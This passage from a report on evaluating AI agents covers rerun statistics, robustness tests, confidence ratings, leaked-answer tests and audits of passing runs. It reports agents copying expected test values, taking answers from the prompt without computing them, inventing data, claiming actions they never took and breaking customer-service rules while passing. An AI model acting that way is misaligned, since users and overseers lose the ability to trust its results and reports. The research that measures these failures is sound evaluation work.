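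### Stable scores and unstable tasks

A steady overall score can hide unsteady results on many individual tasks. *AgentLens: Production-Assessed Trajectory Reviews for Coding Agent Evaluation* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested coding assistants on 16 everyday programming jobs, each with a relaxed and an irritable simulated user, for a total of 32 test points. One agent, based on GLM-5.1, ran five times on all 32, and its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100.

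On the automatic checks, the agent passed 15 points in all five runs and one point in none. The other 16 were unstable.

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

From the same runs, someone could report the agent's pass rate as 97% (test points passed at least once), 72.5% (the average) or 47% (points passed every time). The counts also imply that after passing a point once, the agent would pass it again about 82% of the time. That rate is fairly high for an agent with so many unstable results, mostly because of the 15 points it never failed.

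Some of those 15 points may be unstable too, because an agent with an 0.8 chance of passing a task on each run will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent succeeds with probability q, it passes all of n independent runs with probability q^n. If it passes them all and q^n is 0.05 or less, the evaluator can reject a success probability of q or lower with 95% confidence. Five passes are enough to reject 0.5, since 0.5^5 is about 0.03, but four are not, since 0.5^4 is about 0.06. If one run fails, the evaluator must instead add the probabilities of no failures and of exactly one, and compare the sum with 0.05.

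| Success probability to reject | Total runs if none fails | Total runs if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 or lower | 14 | 22 |
| 0.9 or lower | 29 | 46 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of runs before starting. If someone plans 29 runs, sees one failure and continues to 46, hoping to see no more failures, an agent with a success probability of exactly 0.9 gets two chances to look better than it is. The probability of wrongly concluding that it succeeds more than 90% of the time then rises from just under 5% to about 7%.

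The surprising first pass doesn't belong in the count either. The user chose this task because the agent had passed it, so only the new runs are a fair test.

Good agents will often miss the stricter targets. An agent that passes 95% of its runs has only a 23% chance of passing 29 in a row. So after one failure, the evaluator doesn't yet know whether the agent's success probability is above 0.9, which may be all that a cautious user needs to know.

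The 95% level describes how often the test goes wrong, not how likely the agent is to be reliable, which depends on what the user believed before the runs. For example, a user might start from the previous section's beta distribution, in which success probabilities average 10%. After five passes in five fresh runs, that user should put the chance of another pass at 55%, or a little higher after counting the original pass with suitable allowance for selection. The figure rises to 76% after 14 straight passes and 87% after 29. Someone with good reason to trust a low forecast therefore needs more evidence than the table suggests.

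Showing that a success was a fluke takes far fewer runs than showing that an agent is reliable. An agent with a 0.05 probability of fixing the clock-change bug will fail both of its next two runs about 90% of the time, while an agent with a 0.9 probability will fail both only 1% of the time. Two reruns are therefore often enough to check whether the first pass was a rare accident, but a user who plans to leave the agent unsupervised may need dozens.

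### What identical reruns miss

Even after 29 passes in a row, an evaluator can't tell whether an agent is competent or copies the tests' expected values every time. Podivilov and colleagues point out that an agent can satisfy a pass-or-fail check while using a brittle shortcut or skipping validation the user asked for. The evaluator has to look at the work itself to find these problems.

A grading error can also recur on every run. In τ-bench, the grader compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

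Repeated failure can be misleading too. Kimi K2.6 came last in the coding comparison by Podivilov and colleagues, and more runs on the same setup would probably have left it there. But according to reviews of its run records, most of the trouble came from a fault at the service hosting the model, which garbled the model's instructions to its tools. The low pass rate was correct for that combination of model and service but poor evidence about the model itself. Faulty tasks can also cause repeated failure, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no passes.

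Identical reruns measure consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as only one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety. Reruns can show that the coding agent repairs this bug nine times out of ten, but the user needs it repaired only once, and the next bug will be different.

Some tasks can't be repeated. An agent that negotiates a refund with a real customer can't have the same conversation again, because the customer remembers the first one. Sending an email or buying shares also changes the conditions under which a second run would start. An evaluator can rerun the task in a simulation, as τ-bench does with its model-played customers, but the result depends on how closely the simulation matches the original. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the agent on similar real tasks. That gives an average success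 rate for the group, but the agent's chance of success on the original task may have been much higher or lower.

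## Running the task under changed conditions

Changing details that shouldn't matter can sometimes separate a real repair from copied test values, which rerunning the clock-change task unchanged can't do. A real repair depends on the rule for when clocks change, not on how the user phrased the bug report or whether a tool prints a date as 2026-10-25 or Oct 25, 2026. If the agent fails after such a change, its earlier passes probably relied on something besides the bug.

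| Change | In the clock-change case | What the agent needs to keep passing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The user types the bug report in a hurry, with abbreviations and a typo | A grasp of the request, whatever its phrasing |
| Altered tool formats | The file search returns its results under new field names | Attention to what the results mean, not where they appear |
| Injected faults | The test program times out once | The ability to notice the error and try again |
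| Removed or falsified information | Someone deletes the list of expected times, or replaces them with wrong ones | A way to work out the right time from the rule |

One failure after a change proves little, because an agent may fail 40% of its runs even when nothing has changed. The evaluator has to compare pass rates, and with few runs, chance can produce a large difference. Suppose the agent passes nine of ten unchanged runs but only four of ten reworded ones. If the rewording had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 6% of the time.

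### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a team at Princeton University applied several of these changes to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

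Each agent first ran every task five times without changes. The team then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of a casual user, with abbreviations, fragments and typos. In other runs, software injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed date and time formats. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing. The team set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. They warn that agents running at higher temperatures may be less reliable than these results suggest.

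The team scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs the agent passed. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The team intended this, to measure consistency separately from ability, but the score is hard to interpret without the pass rate. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the questions got harder, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

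Five runs also make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. An agent with a success probability of 0.5 ought to score 0, but its five runs sometimes agree by chance, and it scores 0.2 on average. With K runs and a true success probability of p, the expected score is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For a coin flip this comes to 1/K, so it is still 0.05 with 20 runs. An evaluator can remove the excess by multiplying the average score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. For example, the GLM-5.1 coding agent from the previous section, which passed 15 of 32 test points in all five runs, has a raw score of 0.59 and a corrected score of 0.49.

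All 15 models had low consistency, and the newest ones weren't reliably more consistent across both benchmarks, even though pass rates had risen steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Most agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

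### Rewording and technical faults

The team measured robustness by dividing the pass rate under a change by the ordinary pass rate and capping the result at 1. For faults and altered formats, most models scored close to 1. Rewording lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little on the airline tasks, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. The team attributes the difference to the airline agent having only a few valid actions, so it can misread a request slightly and still take the right one. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a completely different web search, and later steps build on the mistake.

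The server faults were milder than they sound, which may explain the surprising result that agents coped better with them than with casually typed questions. The software selected 20% of tool calls for a fault. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of those calls up to three times before returning anything to the agent, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of all calls would therefore end in an error visible to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls would see at least one error in roughly a third of its runs, so these results are weak evidence of how agents cope with frequent faults.

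The robustness ratio also compares totals, so it would be 1 if rewording turned ten passes into failures and ten failures into passes. A high ratio is reassuring about the agent in general, but a user who cares about one particular success still has to test that task with reworded instructions.

GPT-4o also checked the airline run records for broken rules, which a pass rate can miss. It found fewer violations by the most recent models. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

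### Confidence ratings after the run

After an agent finished a task in the Princeton study, the researchers showed it the full record of its run and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings have an advantage over the coding agent's 10% forecast because the agent giving them could see which errors it had encountered.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. So a newer model's ratings are no better than an older one's for deciding which GAIA answers to check.

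The airline results are worse than the trends suggest. All the agents were still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, modestly. For most models, setting aside the runs with the lowest ratings would have been no better than setting aside runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to flag their failures. On GAIA, where discrimination hadn't improved, most models' ratings were at least modestly useful for identifying failures.

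Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA, so when it succeeds after giving itself a low rating, the success is less surprising than the rating implies.

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from bad grading. If an agent solves a task but the answer key is wrong, its justified confidence is counted as overconfidence. The agents' confidence ratings looked better on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50 in almost every case, mainly because of better calibration.

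### Supplying a right answer or a wrong one

An agent that can search may find the answer to the question it is working on, and its pass then shows only that it can copy. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, built a test for this called AcquaBench. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and ran each question under three conditions:

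- **CLEAN:** The agent searches the benchmark's usual passages. These contain the supporting facts, but the researchers add no answer.
- **GOLD:** The researchers add a sentence to one passage that states the correct answer.
- **SHAM:** They add the same sentence to the same passage, but with a wrong answer of similar type and length, taken from another question.

The question, model, search tool and grader stay the same throughout. If GOLD scores are higher than CLEAN scores, the added sentence helped, but perhaps only by drawing attention to the right passage. The SHAM sentence would draw attention in the same way, so a gap between GOLD and SHAM scores shows that the agents' success depended on whether the supplied answer was correct.

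One question was who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. In the CLEAN condition, Llama-3.1-8B searched for four steps and incorrectly answered with three names. In the GOLD condition, it found the added sentence and correctly answered Alain Robbe-Grillet. In the SHAM condition, the added sentence named Oldham County as the screenwriter, and the agent gave that as its answer.

The main experiment used 135 questions and four versions of the search tool, which differed only in name and layout. Each model therefore had 540 runs per condition.

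| Share of runs passed | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The gaps in the last column combine the gain from a right answer with the loss from a wrong one. For Llama, about 18 of the 26 points are the gain from CLEAN to GOLD, and the other 8 are the loss from CLEAN to SHAM. The gain alone measures how much a leaked answer inflates a score.

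Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5 points in the CLEAN condition, but the lead disappeared in the GOLD condition because the smaller model gained more from the supplied answers.

Luo and Peng also tried splitting the answer between two passages, on a smaller set of 36 questions. In one example, the first passage said that "Key-fbbab9ed" denotes Sam Phillips and the second said that a film was dedicated to that key. GOLD still beat SHAM, by about 12 points for Llama and 15 for the larger Qwen model. A simple detector that looked for one passage matching both the question and the agent's answer had an AUROC of at least 0.92 in the main experiment. On the split answers its AUROC fell to 0.38 and 0.14, so it usually ranked the successes that depended on a supplied answer as less suspicious than the ordinary ones. Checking a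 run record for a single giveaway passage can therefore miss an answer that the agent pieced together.

These results describe groups of runs. If an agent fails a question in CLEAN and passes it in GOLD, the added sentence plausibly caused the pass, but the comparison doesn't prove that for the individual question. An agent can also pass in CLEAN by recalling an answer from its training data. The questions come from a single benchmark and favour short answers, and the models date from 2024. The experiment doesn't estimate how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary evaluations.

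Relying on a supplied answer isn't necessarily a fault either. An agent answering questions from a set of passages is supposed to rely on them, although it might have noticed an impossible answer, such as a county named as the writer of a screenplay. In the clock-change case, the user could leave a note in the project listing the times the tests expect, correct in some runs and an hour off in others. If the program's output changes to match the note, the agent is copying the note instead of applying the rule.

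### When a confirmation goes missing

Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription for $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. If it retries the payment, it charges the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of fault by running tasks in pairs with the same starting conditions and random seed, but with a confirmation missing from one run. The researchers calculated how often agents that passed the ordinary run also passed the run with the fault. This keeps tasks that the agent couldn't do even without the fault from counting as failures to recover.

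The main experiment tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows, including payments, database changes and urgent pager alerts, using 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents passed 83.5% of the ordinary runs. In those pairs, they passed only 46.7% of the runs with a lost confirmation. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, showed the same pattern. They passed about 79% of ordinary runs but recovered only 21% to 22% of the time with software that simply repeated a failed call.

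Because each pair contains only one ordinary run, some agents counted as able to do the task may have been lucky, but luck can explain only a small part of the drop. The Llama models passed every ordinary run on eight of the 12 workflows. By the repeat formula from earlier, at least about 94% of the ordinary passes would have recurred if nothing had gone wrong.

Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. When the connection failed before the service had changed anything, the commercial models recovered 78% of the time by repeating the call. When it failed after the change, they recovered 21% of the time. On four multi-step workflows, the researchers also interrupted the change halfway through, and repeating the call never worked.

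### Whether it is still the same task

One objection to all these tests is that a change may make the task harder, and an agent that fails the harder task may still have been fully competent at the original. The renewal agent had to make a payment. After the fault, it also had to find out whether the first payment had gone through, which takes different skills and perhaps different tools.

The results of Sah and colleagues support this objection. On four workflows, the Llama models passed all 240 ordinary runs but never recovered when the software simply repeated the failed call. Those passes clearly weren't lucky. The failures depended heavily on the services, because a repeated call is harmless if it only sets the same value again, but not if it sends a second message. When the researchers made every service discard duplicate calls, rather than only some, the commercial models' recovery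 rate rose from 33% to 97%.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affected recovery. In a follow-up on the 12 workflows, the harness checked whether the first call had worked before repeating it, and did nothing if it couldn't check. Agents then recovered in every pair where they had passed the ordinary run. Doing nothing was always safe in this experiment because the first call had always gone through, so the perfect score overstates how well the method would work elsewhere. Still, the 46.7% figure reflects the model and harness together, so it is not the share of ordinary successes that were competent.

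A change to the task can also interfere with the grading. In another version of AcquaBench, Luo and Peng gave the agent correct answers in a shortened form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", but the grader still compared the agent's reply with the full form. The larger Qwen model scored 10.5 points lower than with no answer supplied. This drop is weak evidence that the agent became less competent, because the grader could mark a correct but shortened answer as wrong.

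Other changes make the task easier. A sample question in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its paraphrases mentions both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. Passing the paraphrase is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it seems.

The objection is right about many failures, but it applies less to small changes. Suppose the agent passes the original clock-change report ten times out of ten and a casually typed version twice. The original passes were repeatable, so calling them lucky would be misleading. But they depended on one phrasing of a request that the user could easily have typed differently, so they weren't competent by the definition used here, which requires a competent success to survive small changes. A lost confirmation is a much larger change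 to the task. A user who expects connections to fail should still test for it, but the result is evidence about future reliability and doesn't settle whether the first pass was lucky.

Running several agents on both versions of a task helps to show whether the change made it harder. If all the agents do worse by a similar amount, the change probably did make the task harder. If one agent's pass rate drops sharply while similar agents do as well as before, that agent was probably relying on a detail of the original. The uneven effect of rewording on GAIA suggests that some models relied on the original wording, though a slightly harder question could also hurt some models more than others.

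In the clock-change case, the user can check the changed tests more directly. Before counting a failure against the agent, the user can run the tests on a repair that is known to work. If that repair fails, the tests are faulty. Even if it passes, the user still needs to make sure that the reworded report contains everything the agent needs to find the bug.

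## Examining how a successful run reached its result

The user can also read the run record of the clock-change repair. It may show the agent tracing the fault to the rule for when clocks change, copying the expected times from the test file, or making one edit after another until the tests passed. The user can often tell from this whether the agent did the intended work, and sometimes whether the tests were too weak to detect that it hadn't. It is harder to tell whether the agent was lucky, because the record covers only one run.

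### Scoring the route to a repair

*AgentLens: Revealing the Lucky Pass Problem in SWE-Agent Evaluation* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores how orderly a coding agent's work was. (Podivilov and colleagues' AgentLens, described earlier, is a different project.) The team, from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, applied the tool to 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 bugs from SWE-bench Verified; 1,136 of the runs passed.

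The tool first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which covers planning and bookkeeping. Its rules depend on the agent's earlier actions, so opening a file counts as exploration at first but as verification once the agent has edited that file. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules matched the consensus about 94% of the time.

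Next, the tool merges five passing runs on the same bug into a reference graph. Runs share a point on the graph where they take equivalent actions, such as searching for the same text with different commands, and branch where their actions differ. The reference used to score a run never includes that run.

The tool then compares the run with the graph and gives it a score out of 100.

| Points | What earns them |
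|---|---|
| 25 | Covering the actions on the closest route through the graph |
| 25 | Coherence, meaning steady progress from exploring to editing to checking |
| 18 | Including every stage of work found in the reference |
| 12 | Going through the stages in a similar order |
| 10 | Taking the reference actions in roughly the right order, with few others |
| 10 | Passing the tests |

Coherence depends on the moves between stages:

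coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Suppose the coding agent reads the program, edits it and runs the tests, then repeats all three steps. It has made four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence is 0.8. It loses a fifth of the coherence points for rereading the code after a test, though a careful developer might do the same.

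Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run a "Lucky Pass" if it scores below 47. They took this cutoff from an earlier set of 278 runs, where a threshold of 46.4 best separated passes from failures. However, the score used for those runs had different weights and gave no points for passing. The current score gives every passing run ten points automatically, so a Lucky Pass earns fewer than 37 of the other 90.

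By this rule, 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. Another 20.2% scored at least 70 and were rated "Ideal", and the remaining 69.1% were "Solid". The share of Lucky Passes varied widely between models.

| Model | Runs passed | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% |
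| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% |

The tool also sorts Lucky Passes into five categories by fixed rules.

| Category | Share of Lucky Passes | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 34.4% | Retries and loops until an edit works, over 36 steps on average |
| Incomplete implementation | 33.6% | Little overlap with the reference, apparently a partial fix that the tests accept |
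| Minimal and unverified | 15.6% | A fix in eight steps or fewer that the agent never checks |
| Divergent but valid | 12.3% | A sound solution by a route missing from the reference |
| Excessive exploration | 4.1% | A very long, unfocused search |

### Untidy work and luck

A Lucky Pass may not be lucky in the sense used here, because the score measures how untidy a run is, not how likely the agent is to succeed again. On one Django bug, GPT-4.1 made the right edit at step 6 and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories. Those steps count against the run, but they came after the repair and can't have helped it pass.

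Some Lucky Passes recur. All six Lucky Passes on a bug in the scikit-learn library came from Claude Opus 4.6, which made a quick fix each time and never checked it. Opus 4.6 averaged about five runs per bug, so it probably passed this one nearly every time. Orderly passes also don't show that a model is reliable, since GPT-4o's passes were mostly orderly but it passed only about a third of its runs.

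Competent runs can be untidy too. Ideal passes were more likely than Lucky Passes to return to an earlier stage, a pattern labeled a regression loop (48% against 18%), partly because Ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough. The two groups differed more clearly in how many steps each blind retry wasted, about 11 in Lucky Passes and three in Ideal ones.

Other Lucky Passes look more like grading failures. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a task about a bug in the Requests library after six steps, having only written a script to reproduce the bug, without editing the program's source. GPT-4.1 passed the same task after 34 steps, also without an edit. If these records are complete, the unrepaired program passes the tests, and an agent that did nothing would presumably pass every time. This bug accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

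Weak tests may also explain the "incomplete implementation" category, as Sahoo and colleagues suggest. But the tool assigns the category automatically, largely from how little a run overlaps with the reference. Someone would have to read the patches to confirm that they were incomplete.

The reference is imperfect because any passing run can go into it, including a Lucky Pass. On 30 of the 47 bugs, the available runs included at least one. When the researchers rebuilt the graphs with a different selection of runs, the Lucky rate was 8.3% instead of 10.7%. Removing all Lucky Passes from those new graphs raised it to 9.2%. Including Lucky Passes in the reference therefore makes only a small difference, although the rate depends on which runs go into the graph.

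That check can't remove a tidy run in which the agent cheated. If most agents fixed the clock-change program by copying the expected times, the graph would include copying as a good route, and an agent that copied neatly would score well.

The graph can also penalise good work that takes an approach it doesn't contain. GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then repaired it and checked the result several times. The run scored 37 and counted as a Lucky Pass because its route shared so little with the reference. Leaving out all 15 such "divergent but valid" passes lowers the overall Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

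### A test of whether Lucky Passes recur

Sahoo and colleagues don't report whether Lucky Passes recur less often than other passes. An evaluator could find out by comparing passes on different bugs or by different agents. Two passes by the same agent on the same bug can't show a difference, because they share one success probability, however different their records look.

The evaluator could label one passing run for each combination of agent and bug, then run that agent on that bug again. If the label is evidence of luck, the new runs should fail more often after Lucky Passes than after other passes. The evaluator would also need to compare bugs of similar difficulty, perhaps judged by how often other agents pass them. Otherwise, a difference might only show that hard bugs make agents both untidy and unreliable.

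Suppose Lucky Passes recurred 60% of the time and other passes 80%. With one new run for each pass, the evaluator would need about 80 passes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the evaluator would need more, because ten bugs account for 63% of the Lucky Passes and results on the same bug aren't independent.

Existing records could support a first attempt. The AgentLens data contain an average of nearly five runs per model on each bug. Two other collections each have one of the necessary features. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 agents on the same 500 bugs, which helps control for difficulty, but has only about one run per agent on each bug. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) has five runs for each of four models, but on only 50 of those bugs.

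### Four checks on a recorded pass

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, combine an audit of the record with repeated runs, so their results bear more directly on luck. They apply four checks to a score that a benchmark has already recorded:

- **Marking:** They run the benchmark's grader again on the saved output. A pass clears this check only if the grader passes it again.
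- **Source of the answer:** They trace each correct value to a command the agent ran, a file it read, the prompt, or text it typed by hand. A value that the agent should have computed but apparently didn't counts as "gamed".
- **Final claim:** They compare what the agent said at the end with the result of the second marking.
- **Repetition:** They examine five runs of the task. The pass clears this check only if all five land in the same band, which can be pass, partial credit or fail.

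Fixed rules decide the verdicts, but a language model, GPT-5.5, labels some of the evidence by a majority of three votes. The researchers tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. On the 50 tasks with repeated runs from every agent, the benchmark had recorded 84 passes, of which only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. In public runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four.

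| Passes that failed each check | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) | What a failure is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | 34 | 24 | The grader or the saved output |
| Source of the answer | 31 | 19 | Unearned success |
| Final claim | 7 | 12 | Honest reporting |
| Repetition | 20 | 68 | Luck |

A pass can fail several checks, so the columns don't add up to the number rejected. Not every failure counts against the agent, since ten of the 34 marking failures on Agents' Last Exam came from tasks whose grader the researchers couldn't run offline. Without those ten, 19 of 74 passes (25.7%) cleared every check.

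Luck was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, but on Agents' Last Exam, marking and unexplained answers removed more passes than luck did. A single agent can also have much more of one problem than the other. In a later test on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 gamed answers on only 6 of 97 tasks, but 12 of its 20 recorded passes failed the repetition check.

### Unstable passes

The repetition check is stricter than this report's definition of competent success, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will fail at least one of five runs 41% of the time.

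In the Terminal-Bench figures, the 112 passes that cleared the check recurred in every run. The other 68 came from tasks that the agents passed in about 60% of runs on average, or about half of runs when the recorded pass is left out. Across all 180 passes, a recorded pass recurred about 81% of the time, much more often than one might expect from the 42% clearance rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs of each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. The published pass rate implies 84 passes in total. The 12 reliable tasks account for 60 of these, and the other 12 account for 24, an average of two passes in five runs. For a pass picked at random from the 84, another run of the same task would pass between 79% and 86% of the time.

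Qwen3.8-Max was less consistent on the scientific software tasks in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026). Given three attempts at each task, it passed 838 at least once but only 129 all three times. If one of its passing runs were picked at random and the task rerun, it would pass again only about half the time.

Five runs also give only a rough verdict on any one task. In one set of repeats, Sonnet's results changed band on 22 of the 87 tasks. In a separate set on 50 of those tasks, the results changed band on 23, compared with about 13 expected if the 50 had been chosen at random. Sediqin and colleagues, who report both results, treat the verdict itself as a sample.

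One of the 19 passes that cleared every check was probably lucky. Gemini 3.6 Flash got full marks on a task when the benchmark first recorded its score, then zero in all five repeats. The task still passed the stability check because the five repeats agreed with one another. Unless the task or its setup had changed in the meantime, a user who relied on that pass would have been misled. The researchers note that if the repeats also had to match the recorded band, 18 passes would remain.

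### Answers without a visible source

GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a task to annotate a clinical genetic variant, and a second marking upheld the pass. However, the prompt contained the answer the agent was supposed to compute, so the pass was unearned. It was also unstable, since the five repeats scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. By contrast, Sonnet passed an option-pricing task with all 60 values traceable to its inputs or computations, and it got full marks in all five repeats.

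Most gamed answers matched the correct answer, but the researchers found no sign that the agent had computed or read the value. They checked all 63 such verdicts for Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and upheld every one. This confirms that the evidence was missing, but doesn't show where the value came from. A model might sometimes work out a number correctly without running a command, and some people would count that as doing the work. Sediqin and colleagues say the verdict doesn't imply an intent to cheat.

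The check often misses answers that the agent's own code wrote. When the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had previously looked clean, it caught 36 of the 38 that had no source but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's own code had written. It would probably miss an agent that copied the expected times into the clock-change program, because the program would then produce those times itself.

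### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

A customer service agent can leave a database in the correct state after misquoting the refund policy or claiming to have done something it never did. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, then had GPT-5 read the records of those runs alongside the rules and the correct answers.

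For each run, GPT-5 judged whether the agent had obeyed the rules, described them accurately, done what it claimed, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A pass counted as clean only if it met all six conditions.

| | Runs passed | Runs passed cleanly | Tasks passed in all four runs | Tasks passed cleanly in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | | | | |
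| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| **Airline** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of passes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. Mistral passed more shop runs than Kimi but had fewer clean passes.

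Corrupt passes differ in how much of the job the agent did. An agent that issues a forbidden refund has failed to do the job, while one that makes the right booking but misstates a rule along the way has done most of it, though it may have misled the customer. The test treats both as failures. GPT-5's most common violation on the airline tasks was taking actions that the rules didn't allow, whereas Mistral more often misreported data, for example by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds. The benchmark's grader was too weak to catch either kind of violation.

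The repeated runs give some evidence that GPT-5 depended more on luck to follow the proper procedure than to get the right result. It handled 87% of the shop tasks cleanly at least once in four runs, but only 24% cleanly every time, so its violations mostly appeared in some runs of a task and not in others. After an ordinary success, it would pass all of the next three runs about 73% of the time, but after a clean success, it would handle all of the next three cleanly only about 41% of the time.

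Some of that inconsistency may come from the judge. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline passes the judge had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts for each model. This review covered only flagged passes, so it doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which might have helped its results.

The review found a few accidental passes. The model playing the customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. Some of those runs still passed. Such a pass is unearned, and it is also lucky if the simulated customer usually gives the agent time to act.

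### Repairs that maintainers would reject

Evaluators can also judge a pass by showing the patch to someone who maintains the program. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and the models that wrote them dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

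The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted acceptance rate was, on average, about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

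Maintainers' fussiness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also counted a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

METR doesn't treat the rejections as proof that the models couldn't do better. Each agent submitted one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise a patch after feedback. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and newer models might do better. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and it covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

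When judging a single passing run, the reason for a rejection matters more than the total number of rejections. Some rejected patches had passed the tests even though they failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. A rejection for style doesn't mean the repair was lucky, because an agent can repair a bug properly and still write code that a maintainer wants changed. METR didn't rerun the agents, so even an accepted patch could have come from a lucky run.

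## Asking agents to forecast their own success

How surprising the clock-change pass was depends on how good the agent's forecasts are, which we can't tell from its run record or a maintainer's opinion of its patch. Since late 2025, several researchers have compared many forecasts with the results, mostly for coding agents. They found the agents so overconfident that low forecasts are uncommon, so there is little direct evidence about passes that follow a low forecast, as this one did.

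### Before, during and after a run

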